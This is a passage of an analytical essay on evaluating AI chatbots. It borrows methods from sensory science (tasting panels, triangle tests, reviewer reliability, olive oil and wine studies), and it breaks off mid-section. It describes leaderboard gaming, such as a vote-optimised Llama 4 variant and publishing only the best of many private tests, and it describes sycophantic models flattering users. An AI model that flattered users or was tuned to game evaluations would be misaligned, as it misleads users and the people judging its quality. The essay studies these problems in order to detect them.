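Food and drink companies see this problem when they compare tastings with trials at home. In a central location test, people try small samples in a room the researchers control, which makes it easy to hide the brands and keep conditions equal. In a home-use test, people take the product home and consume it as they normally would. A very sweet drink may win the tasting because the first sip is pleasant, then lose at home because a whole can is cloying.

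Malcolm Gladwell popularised that explanation for the failure of New Coke in his book *Blink* (2005). Coca-Cola replaced its formula in April 1985 after taste tests with, by its own count, nearly 200,000 people. Business histories usually report that tasters preferred the new drink to the old one by about 55% to 45%, and that only 30,000 to 40,000 of them had tried the final formula. Even with 30,000 tasters, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point, so the win was almost certainly not due to chance. The public was furious anyway, and Coca-Cola brought the old drink back after 79 days.

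The sip may explain some of this, but it can't explain all of it. People in a blind tasting choose the drink they like better, but they don't say how they would feel if the other one disappeared from the shops. A month-long home trial would have missed the anger too, if the people in it assumed they could always go back to the old Coke. Similarly, users in an A/B test rate the answers in front of them, not the withdrawal of a model they are used to.

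### Optimising for votes

A preference score becomes a weaker measure of model quality the more a company uses it to choose its models. LMArena, the best-documented case, turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom, much as chess ratings do.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which it had labelled experimental, in LMArena's rankings. It came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version Meta released to the public was a different one that gave shorter, plainer answers with fewer emoji, though many people assumed the two were the same. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human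 preference". When LMArena ranked the public version, it placed well behind the leading models, according to AiNews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before launching Llama 4. The site let companies test variants privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that doesn't affect whether their statistical argument is valid.

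Choosing the best of many scores is misleading. Suppose a company tests 27 variants, each in its own test of 4,000 comparisons like the earlier one, and every variant is exactly as good as the current model. Each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%. OpenAI took a smaller risk of the same kind when it chose HH from a handful of versions.

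Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 17-point gap means the higher-scored model is expected to win about 52.4% of the time. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That's true, but a company exploits that noise when it keeps the higher score. LMArena had a better argument about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that the figure depends on how much they assumed the variants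 would differ. It estimated that a company would gain around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to a win rate of about 51.6%. Even that gain would disappear as new people voted.

Fresh votes correct for a lucky score, but they wouldn't have corrected the Llama 4 result, because new voters would presumably have liked the long, cheerful answers as much as the first voters did. Training on LMArena data may cause a similar problem. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of LMArena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result isn't evidence about human votes. It also argued, in an introduction to the site, that helping models suit the preferences of millions of people is good. Whether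 it is good depends on how closely those people's votes match their interests.

The platform has changed a good deal since then. After the Llama 4 dispute, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons and tightened its policy. In reply to Singh and colleagues, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. It has kept a public log of changes to its methods since July 2025, and it changed its name to Arena in January 2026. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows only models generally available to the public on the leaderboard, which should keep out another entry like Meta's.

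Arena also no longer relies on votes alone. It has worked on statistical methods that separate the effect of tone and formatting from other reasons for preferring an answer. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a measure of how reliably an agent's commands work. Since October 2026, an AI judge has decided which failures were the agent's fault. Charm does not make up for failed commands on this measure.

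### Repairing the test

The simplest fix is a longer test, which would have shown the fading appeal of the friendship-seeking models. A company can run one without delaying a release for months by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the old model after launch and continuing the comparison. The company has to count everyone it originally assigned to each version, because if people who hate the new model stop using the product, the average rating among those who remain will rise.

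However, a longer test isn't enough when people like the defect. Throughout the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants found the sycophantic AI more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one. A company that extended its preference test from a day to three weeks would have become more confident in the wrong model.

To check for harm to a minority, the company should compare results by user group. It should choose the groups before it sees the data and recruit extra people from the small ones. Otherwise it is likely to find problems that aren't there: with 20 independent groups and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a spurious difference. This check can also miss harm, because a harm spread evenly over all users looks the same in every group. Sycophancy may be such a harm. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that it mainly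 affected people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, and Cheng and colleagues found its effects across a broad range of participants.

A company needs measures of the harm itself, and a rule that they must not get worse, however popular the candidate model is. People who run A/B tests often call these guardrail metrics. The choice of measure matters because some measures can improve while the harm continues. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict, and some of them saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered people's trust in the AI and their interest in using it again, but it didn't reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. A company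 that used excessive trust as its guardrail would have thought the banner was working.

The rule also needs a limit that the company sets in advance, because a small test can easily show "no significant change." Suppose the current model flatters users in 5% of answers, and the company will tolerate a rise of no more than one percentage point. It grades 4,000 answers from each version and finds flattery in 5.5% of the candidate's. The half-point rise is about one standard error, so it isn't statistically significant, and the candidate would pass if that were the only standard. But the 95% upper confidence limit on the rise is about 1.3 points, which is more than the company will tolerate. The company should either fix the model or grade more answers. If the rise stayed at half a point, the company would need to grade about 11,000 answers from each version to bring the upper confidence limit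 below one point.

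## Choosing, training and checking the reviewers

Grading thousands of answers for flattery is useful only if the graders can recognise flattery and would give the same grades a week later. Food companies test their trained tasting panels for these abilities before relying on them, as they would test a measuring instrument. OpenAI has described its expert testers as experienced, but that doesn't show that they are consistent.

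### Recruitment and screening

Under the International Organization for Standardization's current guidance on choosing tasters, *Sensory analysis* (2023), a company recruits candidates, screens them, trains those who pass, and checks that the training worked before anyone serves on a panel. In *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation*, Sipos, Nyitrai and colleagues (2021) pass on a rule of thumb that a company should recruit 40 people and keep 20 to have ten at every session. Ares and Varela cite an estimate that 30% of volunteers aren't sensitive or reliable enough to qualify.

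The company could screen candidates for attention rather than taste by giving each of them 30 conversations, ten with a planted fault, such as the model abandoning a correct answer as soon as the user objects. It would keep the people who find most of the faults and flag few of the sound conversations. Candidates would also have to describe what they noticed precisely enough for colleagues to check it.

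ISO advises companies that recruit from their own staff to avoid anyone too personally involved with the product, especially on the technical or commercial side, because they can bias the results. OpenAI's testers design models, so they are close to the kind of people this advice would exclude. Still, staff are available at short notice, and an internal panel makes it easier to keep an unreleased model confidential. ISO also warns of problems with hierarchy. At an AI company, a junior tester may hesitate to fault a model that a senior colleague has spent months on. A company could largely avoid these problems by using employees from other departments, or by mixing staff with outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements.

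On a tasting panel, a leader chooses the tests, presents the samples, interprets the results and decides how much the tasters should know beforehand. In model review, the leader should probably be someone who didn't build the candidate and isn't responsible for its launch date. Sipos and colleagues also recommend drawing on a pool of qualified people, since using the same few for every test leads to elitism and other problems.

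### A shared vocabulary and reference samples

Besides agreeing on a vocabulary, a trained panel rates each property against reference samples. For sweetness, these might be sugar solutions of known strength.

A model-review panel would start from the company's written behaviour standard and break its broad terms into specific behaviours that a reader can point to. "Sycophantic" could cover agreeing with a claim the model has good reason to think false, dropping a correct answer under pressure, calling an ordinary question brilliant, or praising a plan without mentioning its main flaw. Reviewers can rate each behaviour separately, and a model may show one without the others.

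The panel also needs sample conversations to show what the scores mean. Suppose reviewers rate unearned praise from 0 to 10. In the sample for 0, the model might politely explain why a business will lose money. In the sample for 5, it might mention the losses after three paragraphs of compliments, and in the sample for 10, it might tell the user to quit their job and start the business immediately. The samples should also cover borderline cases, such as a reply to someone who explicitly asked for a pep talk.

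Without common reference points, experts can recognise the same fault and still disagree about when to report it. In *Sensory analysis in oenology*, Santamaría-López, Suárez and Nart (2025) compared thirteen expert wine panels in Spain, each with 6 to 15 tasters, over three sessions. The panels generally agreed when they detected common faults, but they identified them at significantly different concentrations. Two teams of model reviewers could likewise share a definition of flattery while one flags far more answers than the other.

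A score sheet can influence what reviewers find. The American programme that certifies beer judges uses a sheet listing possible faults to mark, and Sipos and colleagues report that some experts think this encourages tasters to go looking for faults. Someone reviewing a model with a list of twelve kinds of misconduct may worry about seeming lazy if they mark none. Including plenty of sound conversations in the practice material, and telling reviewers that many will be sound, should help.

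A written standard also won't contain everything an expert knows. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model predict the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. They first adjusted the model using information about each expert's professional background, then added the criteria the experts said they used. The criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. Examples were more useful. Adjusting the model with a single scored proposal raised its average accuracy from 16% to 22%.

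The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, and a larger model might have used the text better. Still, the result is a reason to teach reviewers with scored examples as well as rules.

### Practice with feedback

In practice sessions, reviewers would rate conversations alone, see the agreed ratings and the reasons for them, and then try again with new conversations. According to Ares and Varela, the first few sessions bring the biggest gains in telling samples apart and reaching a consensus. Recommendations for total training time run from 10 hours to over 100. Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* that training should continue until the panel's measured performance is good enough.

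Much published food research doesn't show that its panels met any such test. Djekic and colleagues looked at 179 supposedly trained panels in recent papers. More than 80% of the studies did not report how long the training lasted, only about 12% reported validating it, and about 20% reported any assessment of the panel's performance. In 44% of the studies, the only evidence of competence was a statement that the panel was trained. Twelve papers cited earlier studies for the details, and some of those earlier studies cited still older ones.

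The survey left out two specialist sensory journals because their papers explain methods much better, so the best work in the field is probably more careful than the papers it covered. But calling reviewers "trained" guarantees very little. If an AI company says trained reviewers approved its model, outsiders should ask how the company knows the training worked.

### Blind and independent judgement

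Even when reviewers don't know which version produced an answer, the order of the answers can affect their ratings. After a gushing answer, an ordinary one may seem cold. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), a companion volume on measuring a panel's performance, deals with this by balancing the order in which assessors taste the samples. Four assessors tasting four samples, for example, could use the orders ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA, so that each sample comes immediately after each of the others exactly once.

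Reviewers also need to record their ratings before they talk, so that each rating is a separate observation. If one person posts in a shared channel that a candidate is too eager to please and four others agree, the company may have only one observation rather than five.

Professional tasters in industries such as coffee, tea and wine often work without these precautions. Ares and Varela say that these tasters are very sensitive to the one product they know, but usually work alone or in small groups and often know something about the samples in advance. In one comparison using wine, members of a trained panel agreed with one another more than the experts did, but the experts were better at distinguishing between properties. An AI company's model designers resemble these professional tasters more than they resemble a trained panel.

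### Measuring a reviewer

ISO measures repeatability, discrimination and agreement separately, because an assessor can do well on one and badly on another. In an invented example, three reviewers rate unearned praise in six answers, then rate them again weeks later without knowing the answers are repeats. The rest of the panel gave the six answers average ratings of 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8.

| Reviewer | First ratings | Second ratings | Repeatability (error standard deviation) | Discrimination (F) | Agreement (correlation with panel) |
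|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 0.58 | 43 | 0.996 |
| B | 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 6, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.41 | 0.8 | −0.42 |
| C | 6, 2, 8, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 3, 8, 3, 4, 6 | 0.41 | 51 | −0.02 |

Repeatability is how closely a reviewer's ratings of the same answer match. To get the error standard deviation, the panel leader squares the difference between the two ratings of each answer, adds up the squares, divides by twice the number of answers and takes the square root. Reviewer A's squared differences across six answers add up to 4, so the result is the square root of 4/12, or 0.58. A lower figure means better repeatability, and A's is the highest of the three reviewers.

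Discrimination is a reviewer's ability to tell different answers apart. The usual measure is the F statistic from analysis of variance, which compares the variation between a reviewer's ratings of different answers with the variation between repeated ratings of the same answer. With six answers each rated twice, F has to be above about 4.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Reviewer B's ratings are highly repeatable only because B gives nearly everything a 5, and the F of 0.8 shows that they contain no useful information about the answers.

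Agreement is how closely a reviewer's ratings match those of the others. Reviewer C is consistent and distinguishes sharply between answers, but C's ratings barely correlate with the panel's. C may be counting ordinary warmth as flattery and need more training, or may have noticed something the others missed. The leader should therefore go through the answers with C before dropping anyone from the panel.

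A high correlation can mislead too. ISO warns that with fewer than six samples, the correlation can reach 0.7 by chance. Correlation also doesn't show whether a reviewer is consistently harsh. Someone who rated every answer two points above the panel would have a perfect correlation, yet would flag many more answers at any fixed cut-off. ISO therefore also recommends fitting a line that relates the assessor's scores to the panel's. The line's slope should be close to 1 and its intercept close to 0.

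When reviewers flag conversations instead of rating them, the percentage of conversations they agree on overstates how consistent they are, because most conversations are fine. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of the same 200 conversations, and 10 of their flags coincide. They agree on 180 conversations, or 90%. But two people flagging a tenth of the conversations at random would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

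The company has to run these checks on samples that differ. If the panel as a whole can't distinguish the samples on some property, disagreement between its members probably means only that the samples are very similar.

It also has to repeat the checks. A panel can drift, which means it comes to rate the same reference product differently over time. Reviewers who spend every day with a flattering chatbot could well come to think of its manner as normal. To catch this, the leader can slip old reference conversations into each new batch. If an answer that scored 7 for unearned praise in January scores 5 in June, the panel has changed.

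### What a triangle test shows

In a triangle test, a taster picks the odd one out of three samples. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the test is also a way to select and monitor assessors. For model review, the samples would be three answers to the same prompt, two from one version of the model and one from the other, in random order.

Suppose a reviewer does this with 12 different prompts and picks correctly 8 times. Someone guessing would have a one-in-three chance each time, so the probability of exactly k correct picks is C(12, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(12−k), where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from 12. Adding the probabilities for 8 through 12 correct picks gives 9,969/531,441, or about 1.9%. The chance of seven or more is about 6.6%, so seven wouldn't be enough at the 5% level. A table in The Beer Times, a trade publication, gives the same minimum of eight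 at the 5% level and a minimum of nine at the 1% level.

The figure of 0.019 is for a single reviewer. If 40 candidates took the test and none could tell the versions apart, there would be a 53% chance that at least one scored 8 or more, so anyone who passes should take it again. A good reviewer can also fail. Someone who notices the difference half the time and otherwise guesses will be right in two-thirds of trials, but has only a 63% chance of scoring at least 8 out of 12.

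The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the reviewer saw the same three answers 12 times, one lucky guess could lead to 12 correct picks. The test is also harder with language models than with coffee, because a model usually words its answer differently each time, while two cups from the same pot are almost identical. Two answers from one version may therefore differ as much as answers from two versions. Replacing each single answer with a batch from the same version would make that version's habits easier to recognise.

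Even a perfect score shows only that the reviewer can tell the versions apart. The triangle test volume of ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021) states that the test doesn't determine the size or direction of a difference, or indicate which property is responsible. The reviewer may have noticed that one version uses more bullet points. Or the reviewer may have noticed that one version praises people more, in which case the new version might be the one that praises them less. An objection also needs evidence about a named property and a rule against that property.

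### How consistent experts are

The best-known evidence on expert consistency comes from wine judging. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, including three samples poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

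Hodgson and Cao later developed a test for accrediting wine judges, based on the premise that an expert should give similar scores to identical wines. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2014) describes how they applied it to the results of a major competition. Few judges passed, and many of those who failed had extensive professional experience.

Wine judges are also, on average, substantially less consistent with themselves than experts in fields such as personnel management and meteorology, and they agree less with one another. Individual judges vary enormously in every field. In all of these fields, experts agree with their own earlier judgements more than with their colleagues'.

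Model reviewers may well do better than wine judges, who have to give each wine an overall verdict and get tired when they taste 30 of them. A trained panel rating one defined property has an easier job. But the vibe checks OpenAI described are closer to wine judging, because the testers form an overall impression and apply their own taste. The testers' experience is a poor substitute for a hidden-repeat test, which would cost a company very little.

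The test needs some adapting because people remember text better than the taste of one wine among many. A reviewer who recognises an answer may repeat the earlier rating. To reduce this risk, the leader can wait several weeks before showing the answer again, or change the names and other incidental details.

Some newer evidence comes from judgements of text. Lin and colleagues asked their experts to score some of the business proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. They don't give the number of scores, and those percentages could come from as few as eight, so this is weak evidence of how often experts change their minds.

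Lin and colleagues argue that experts often disagree because they apply different but reasonable standards, and that there may be no single correct standard. This is plausible for a question such as whether a proposal is innovative. It is a weaker defence of a reviewer who keeps changing their own ratings, unless they can explain what they learned in the meantime.

### Whether ordinary users could do the work

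Building a panel takes time and money, and some sensory scientists doubt that it's always necessary. The traditional view is that consumers can't do analytic work because they are less sensitive, confuse one property with another and use rating scales inconsistently. In 1996 Moskowitz argued instead that consumers could rate the strength of sensory properties accurately and produce results similar to a trained panel's. Dugle in 1997 and Hough in 1998 strongly criticised his article. Ares and Varela revived the debate in 2017 and largely agreed with Moskowitz.

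Ares and Varela's best evidence is an experiment with vanilla milk desserts, in which the great majority of consumers couldn't use an intensity scale to show differences in texture. Yet the consumers' average ratings revealed the same significant differences between desserts as a trained panel's did, presumably because many of the individual errors cancelled out. Ares and Varela also think the usual comparison is unfair, since trained assessors get a common vocabulary and clear reference points while consumers often get no precise instructions. Consumers do better after brief familiarisation, and with easier tasks such as ticking every word on a list that applies to the product.

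An AI company could borrow that method. It could ask several hundred users which answer they prefer, and also have them tick words that describe each answer, such as "honest", "pushy" or "over the top". The results would describe the model in terms its users understand, and the company could compare them with its reviewers' ratings.

Trained panels can also miss differences that consumers notice, because of how the panelists are trained and how the samples are prepared. Ares and Varela give the example of two espressos made from the same coffee but with different foam. Drinkers may find one much more bitter, because the foam changes how the coffee feels in the mouth. A highly trained panel may rate them as equally bitter, since its members have learned to judge each property separately. If the panel leader pours the coffee into a thermos flask to keep the samples uniform, the foam disappears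 before anyone tastes it. Similarly, reviewers who rate chatbot answers one at a time won't notice that a model becomes more flattering as it stores more information about a user.

Ares and Varela concluded that the debate about consumers doing analytic work "has already come to an end", but other researchers continued it in six commentaries. In *Authors' reply to commentaries on Ares and Varela*, Ares and Varela (2017) thanked the commentators and said their paper had achieved its main objective, which was to fuel the debate.

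Even Ares and Varela would keep trained panels for some purposes. They expect trained assessors to do better when differences are subtle, and they doubt that consumers could ever replace them in quality control, where someone has to catch small defects before each batch leaves the factory. Reviewing a model before release is more like quality control than developing a new food, because the company has to repeat the work for every candidate, often in confidence, and the most important faults may be ones that users don't recognise as faults.

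### Faults outside the training

Training improves people's ability to tell samples apart in some experiments but not in others. One explanation is that tasters learn to recognise particular products, which doesn't help them with others. In a 2005 study cited by Ares and Varela, Chollet, Valentin and Abdi trained people for two years to describe beer flavours, then compared them with novices. The trained tasters were better at telling apart the beers they had learned, but had no advantage with new ones. On a matching task, they outperformed the novices with both familiar and new beers. Their skill at describing beers seems to have transferred to new beers better than their skill at telling them apart.

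*Becoming a beer expert* reports a similar result with ordinary beer drinkers. They repeatedly tasted top-fermented and bottom-fermented beers and received feedback. They learned to classify those beers but not new ones.

This matters for model review because reviewers are most valuable when they notice a fault that no automated test covers. A panel that has spent months studying flattery may be excellent at detecting it but no better than an attentive user at detecting a new kind of fault. If the panel raises no objection, the company has good evidence that familiar faults are absent but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. The panel's training may still help it describe a new fault after someone has spotted it.

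Training may transfer to new kinds of fault more readily in text than in beer. A reviewer who understands why the standard forbids flattery can work out that a model shouldn't exaggerate its certainty, but understanding beer doesn't help a taster detect a faint flavour. A company can test for transfer by leaving one kind of fault out of the training and later planting examples of it among ordinary conversations. Suppose trained reviewers find 80% of the familiar faults and untrained colleagues find 50%, but both groups find about 40% of the new kind. The company should then rely on the trained panel for known faults and add testers with varied backgrounds to look for others, instead of giving the panel more of the same training.

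It should also be careful about shortening the score sheet. Ares and Varela point out that panels often drop a property when the samples don't differ on it, even though it may matter a great deal to consumers. If the last five versions of a chatbot never encouraged a user's delusions, reviewers might reasonably find that line of the sheet a waste of time. But if it were removed, they would have no prompt to look for the problem in the sixth version.

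### Making use of vibe tests

Informal testing, or "vibe testing", is one way to look for faults that aren't on the sheet. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical, and analysed 40 public comparisons of models from sources such as blogs, forums and video reviews. Of those surveyed, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The most common criterion for judging an answer was correctness, selected by 92%, followed by clarity at 59% and fit with their own work at 41%. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media, so they don't represent chatbot users in general, but their answers show that vibe testing involves more than reacting to a model's tone.

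Itzhak and colleagues define vibe testers as people who adapt both what they ask a model and how they judge its answers. These choices can change which model wins. The researchers used AI models to rewrite standard programming problems for four imaginary users, and had other AI models judge the answers from each user's point of view. When they compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, the win rate for the imaginary beginner was 9% with the original prompts and 94% with the personalised ones. With prompts that were rewritten but not personalised, it was 8%. For the advanced programmer, personalisation only changed the win rate from 88% to 82%. Because AI models played the users, human testers might not show such large swings.

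Two testers who disagree about a candidate model may both be right about what they saw, because one may have asked for help with a spreadsheet and the other for advice about a divorce. Just counting their votes would throw away most of what they learned. The company should ask each tester to save the conversations behind an impression and describe, as well as they can, what was wrong with them.

The panel leader can then test the impression with a blind comparison of the two versions, using reviewers who haven't heard the complaint and mixing in a few repeats and reference samples. If ten reviewers each rate 40 answers at three minutes each, they will finish in two hours.

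## Where trained tasters and consumers disagreed

Reviewers can be consistent, observant and in agreement with one another, and still object to something most users enjoy. Food researchers have studied this by giving the same products to experts and ordinary consumers. Sometimes the experts noticed a fault that consumers had reason to care about, even though many consumers liked the taste. In other cases, the experts may just have learned to enjoy something most people don't.

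### Rancid olive oil in California

In 2011 Claudia Delgado and Jean-Xavier Guinard, sensory scientists at the University of California, Davis, published what Delgado called the first study to compare consumers' preferences for olive oil with expert ratings of its quality. They had 110 olive oil consumers in Northern California taste and rate 22 commercial oils, half imported and half Californian. Every bottle was labelled "extra virgin", a grade that requires some fruitiness and no defects. The researchers compared the consumers' scores with expert tasters' quality ratings and with a descriptive analysis, which measures how strong each flavour is. This let them see which flavours were associated with higher scores from consumers and higher ratings from experts.

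UC Davis' *Olive oil study shows some consumers like it rancid* reports that 74% of the consumers disliked the oils that experts considered high quality, which were bitter, pungent (peppery in the throat) and free of defects, while 44% liked oils with rancid flavours. Olive Oil Times, a trade publication, reports that some consumers also liked fusty, musty or winey flavours, which are all official defects. But consumers agreed with experts about fruitiness, and preferred oils with notes such as ripe fruit, nuts, butter and grass.

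Of the 110 participants, 74% disliked the experts' favourite oils and 44% liked the rancid ones, with margins of error of about eight and nine percentage points. The first figure is clearly a majority, but the second probably isn't. Olive Oil Times wrote that Northern Californians seem to "prefer rancid olive oil", although 56% of the participants didn't like it. Because 74% and 44% add up to 118%, at least 18% of the participants, or about 20 people, both disliked the experts' favourites and liked the rancid oils.

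The experts had detected real properties of the oil. Oil becomes rancid when it oxidises, usually because it is old or badly stored, while bitterness and pungency come mainly from phenolic compounds in the olives. The consumers evidently noticed the bitterness too, since they disliked it. The two groups disagreed mostly about whether these flavours were good or bad, so more sensitive consumers wouldn't necessarily have agreed with the experts.

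Some of the phenolic compounds that make olive oil bitter are also antioxidants, which researchers associate with the oil's health benefits. 74% of the participants said they used olive oil for those benefits, and the same percentage disliked the bitter oils, so at least 48% must have done both. Relying on liking scores would lead a producer away from the health benefits these people said they wanted.

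Rancidity matters for a simpler reason. Someone who pays for extra virgin oil and gets rancid oil hasn't received what the label promised, even if they enjoy it. The experts were right that the oil didn't deserve its grade, but that doesn't mean the consumers were mistaken about what they enjoyed.

### Whether people had got used to it

Guinard said that preferences for smells are "learned, based on exposure". He suspected that the people who liked rancid oil were used to it, because many of the imported oils they bought were already rancid.

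This depends on how much bad oil was on sale. According to UC Davis, 69% of oils sold as extra virgin in the United States failed the sensory or chemical criteria in an earlier study by its Olive Center. A second report examined 134 samples of eight high-volume brands, and nearly three-quarters of the samples of top-selling imported brands failed (*Imported olive oil quality unreliable, study finds*, 2011). Importers disputed the centre's findings. Their trade association said that about 99% of the oil it tested from American shops met the international standards (Los Angeles Times, 2010). The head of the Olive Center stood by the research, which had used an accredited laboratory.

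The importers had an obvious stake in the answer, but Guinard's explanation could be true even if they were right. In *Consumer Perception, Attitudes, Liking and Preferences for Olive Oil*, a research review, Cicerale, Liem and Keast point out that people may also get used to rancid oil by keeping a bottle too long.

Comparisons between countries provide some support. Cicerale and colleagues describe a study in which 100 Spanish and 100 American consumers tasted five extra virgin oils and one refined oil. The Spanish participants preferred the intense, green, peppery oils. The Americans found those oils too bitter and pungent, and liked the bland refined one. Of the Spanish participants, 93% used olive oil every day, compared with 8% of the Americans. We therefore can't use the 74% figure from California to predict what Spaniards would like.

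Another study in the review fits the explanation once olive oil consumption is measured per person. Most of the Danish and French participants described virgin olive oil as tasty, but some of the British ones disliked its flavour. Cicerale and colleagues found the Danish result puzzling because Denmark consumed only 7,000 tons of olive oil in 2013–2014, compared with 61,000 in Britain. But Britain had more than 11 times as many people, so the average Dane consumed about 1.2 kg a year, compared with just under 1 kg for the average Briton. The French consumed more per person than either.

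None of this proves that exposure changes people's tastes. People who already like strong oil will use it more often, and Spaniards differ from Americans in many other ways. A better test would be to randomly assign households either fresh, bitter oil or bland oil for several months, and then ask all of them to taste both.

Even consumers in countries that produce olive oil can disagree with trained tasters. In a University of Naples study of eight popular extra virgin oils, described by the journalist DeAndreis in Olive Oil Times, most consumers disliked bitterness and perceived it as much stronger than experts did. Shoppers may therefore find an oil very bitter even if an expert rates it as only moderately so.

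The evidence from Spain is more favourable to the experts. In *Sensory and Decision Process Dynamics*, a University of Jaén doctoral thesis on how people taste olive oil, Arbeláez-Mejía found that untrained consumers could detect differences in quality and preferred high-quality oils, though they weren't willing to pay more for them. When experts and consumers did the same test, the experts were more sensitive to the oils' properties. But the two groups were about equally confident in their answers, so confidence would have been little help in deciding whom to believe.

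If exposure shapes preferences, a company's earlier products can influence the test of its next one. People who have used a flattering chatbot for a year may find a candid replacement cold, much as people accustomed to bland oil find fresh oil harsh. A company could look for this effect by comparing long-standing users with new ones, or by checking whether the candid model's disadvantage shrinks over several weeks. But users may not come to like the candid model, since the sycophantic AI kept its appeal throughout the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

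### Disagreement about oils without faults

Some experts and consumers disagree even when a product has no defects. *Sensory analysis and consumer acceptance of 140 high-quality extra virgin olive oils* (Valli, Bendini and colleagues, 2013) covers oils entered in a Zurich competition over four years. An accredited Swiss panel found no defects in any of them. Visitors to a gourmet food fair then rated them on a nine-point liking scale. Sixty-eight people rated each oil, and nobody tasted more than six.

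Besides flavours such as bitterness, the panel rated "harmony" (how complex and well balanced an oil's aromas are) and "persistency" (how long that impression lasts). On a combined score for the two, 63 of the 140 oils counted as excellent. Only 27 oils had an average liking score of 6 or more, and 33 scored 5 or less, where 5 is the middle of the scale.

The correlations show where trained tasters and consumers disagreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that liking rose in a straight line as a property increased, and −1 would mean that it fell in a straight line.

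| Panel's rating | Correlation with consumers' liking |
|---|---|
| Bitter | −0.544 |
| Pungent | −0.530 |
| Persistency | −0.205 |
| Harmony | −0.089 |
| Ripe fruity | 0.359 |
| Sweet | 0.420 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for. Bitterness accounts for about 30% of the variation in average liking between oils, and harmony for less than 1%. Consumers therefore noticed and disliked bitterness, while harmony made almost no difference to them.

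Inconsistent tasting, which Hodgson found among wine judges, probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the panel accepted a harmony score only if its members' ratings were close together. A better objection is that the oils were all good. Every one scored above 5.2 on the ten-centimetre harmony scale, and a correlation usually shrinks when a study leaves out the low end of the range. Visitors might well have disliked a badly unbalanced oil, so the results show only that differences in harmony among competition entries didn't matter to them.

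There is also no obvious reason those differences should matter to anyone who doesn't enjoy them. Bitterness at least indicates compounds that may be good for people. But harmony, as the panel defines it, is a quality of the tasting experience, so someone who doesn't enjoy it loses nothing by choosing a different oil.

Valli and colleagues conclude that people should learn more about the health benefits of bitter oils, so that they come to appreciate them. But knowing why experts value bitterness may not make people enjoy it more. In *Virgin olive oil sensory properties*, Predieri, Medoro and colleagues (2013) had consumers taste four oils that a trained panel had also evaluated. Recognising bitterness and pungency as a sign of quality didn't affect how much the consumers liked an oil.

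### Wine, price and training

With wine, it's harder to say what the trained tasters noticed. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers tasted 523 wines costing $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither they nor the people serving knew anything about a wine except its colour. Before discussing a wine, the tasters had to rate it bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers coded from 1 to 4. About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

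The researchers fitted a separate line for each group, using the natural logarithm of the price so that a doubling counts the same at $5 as at $50:

- untrained tasters: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)
- trained tasters: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

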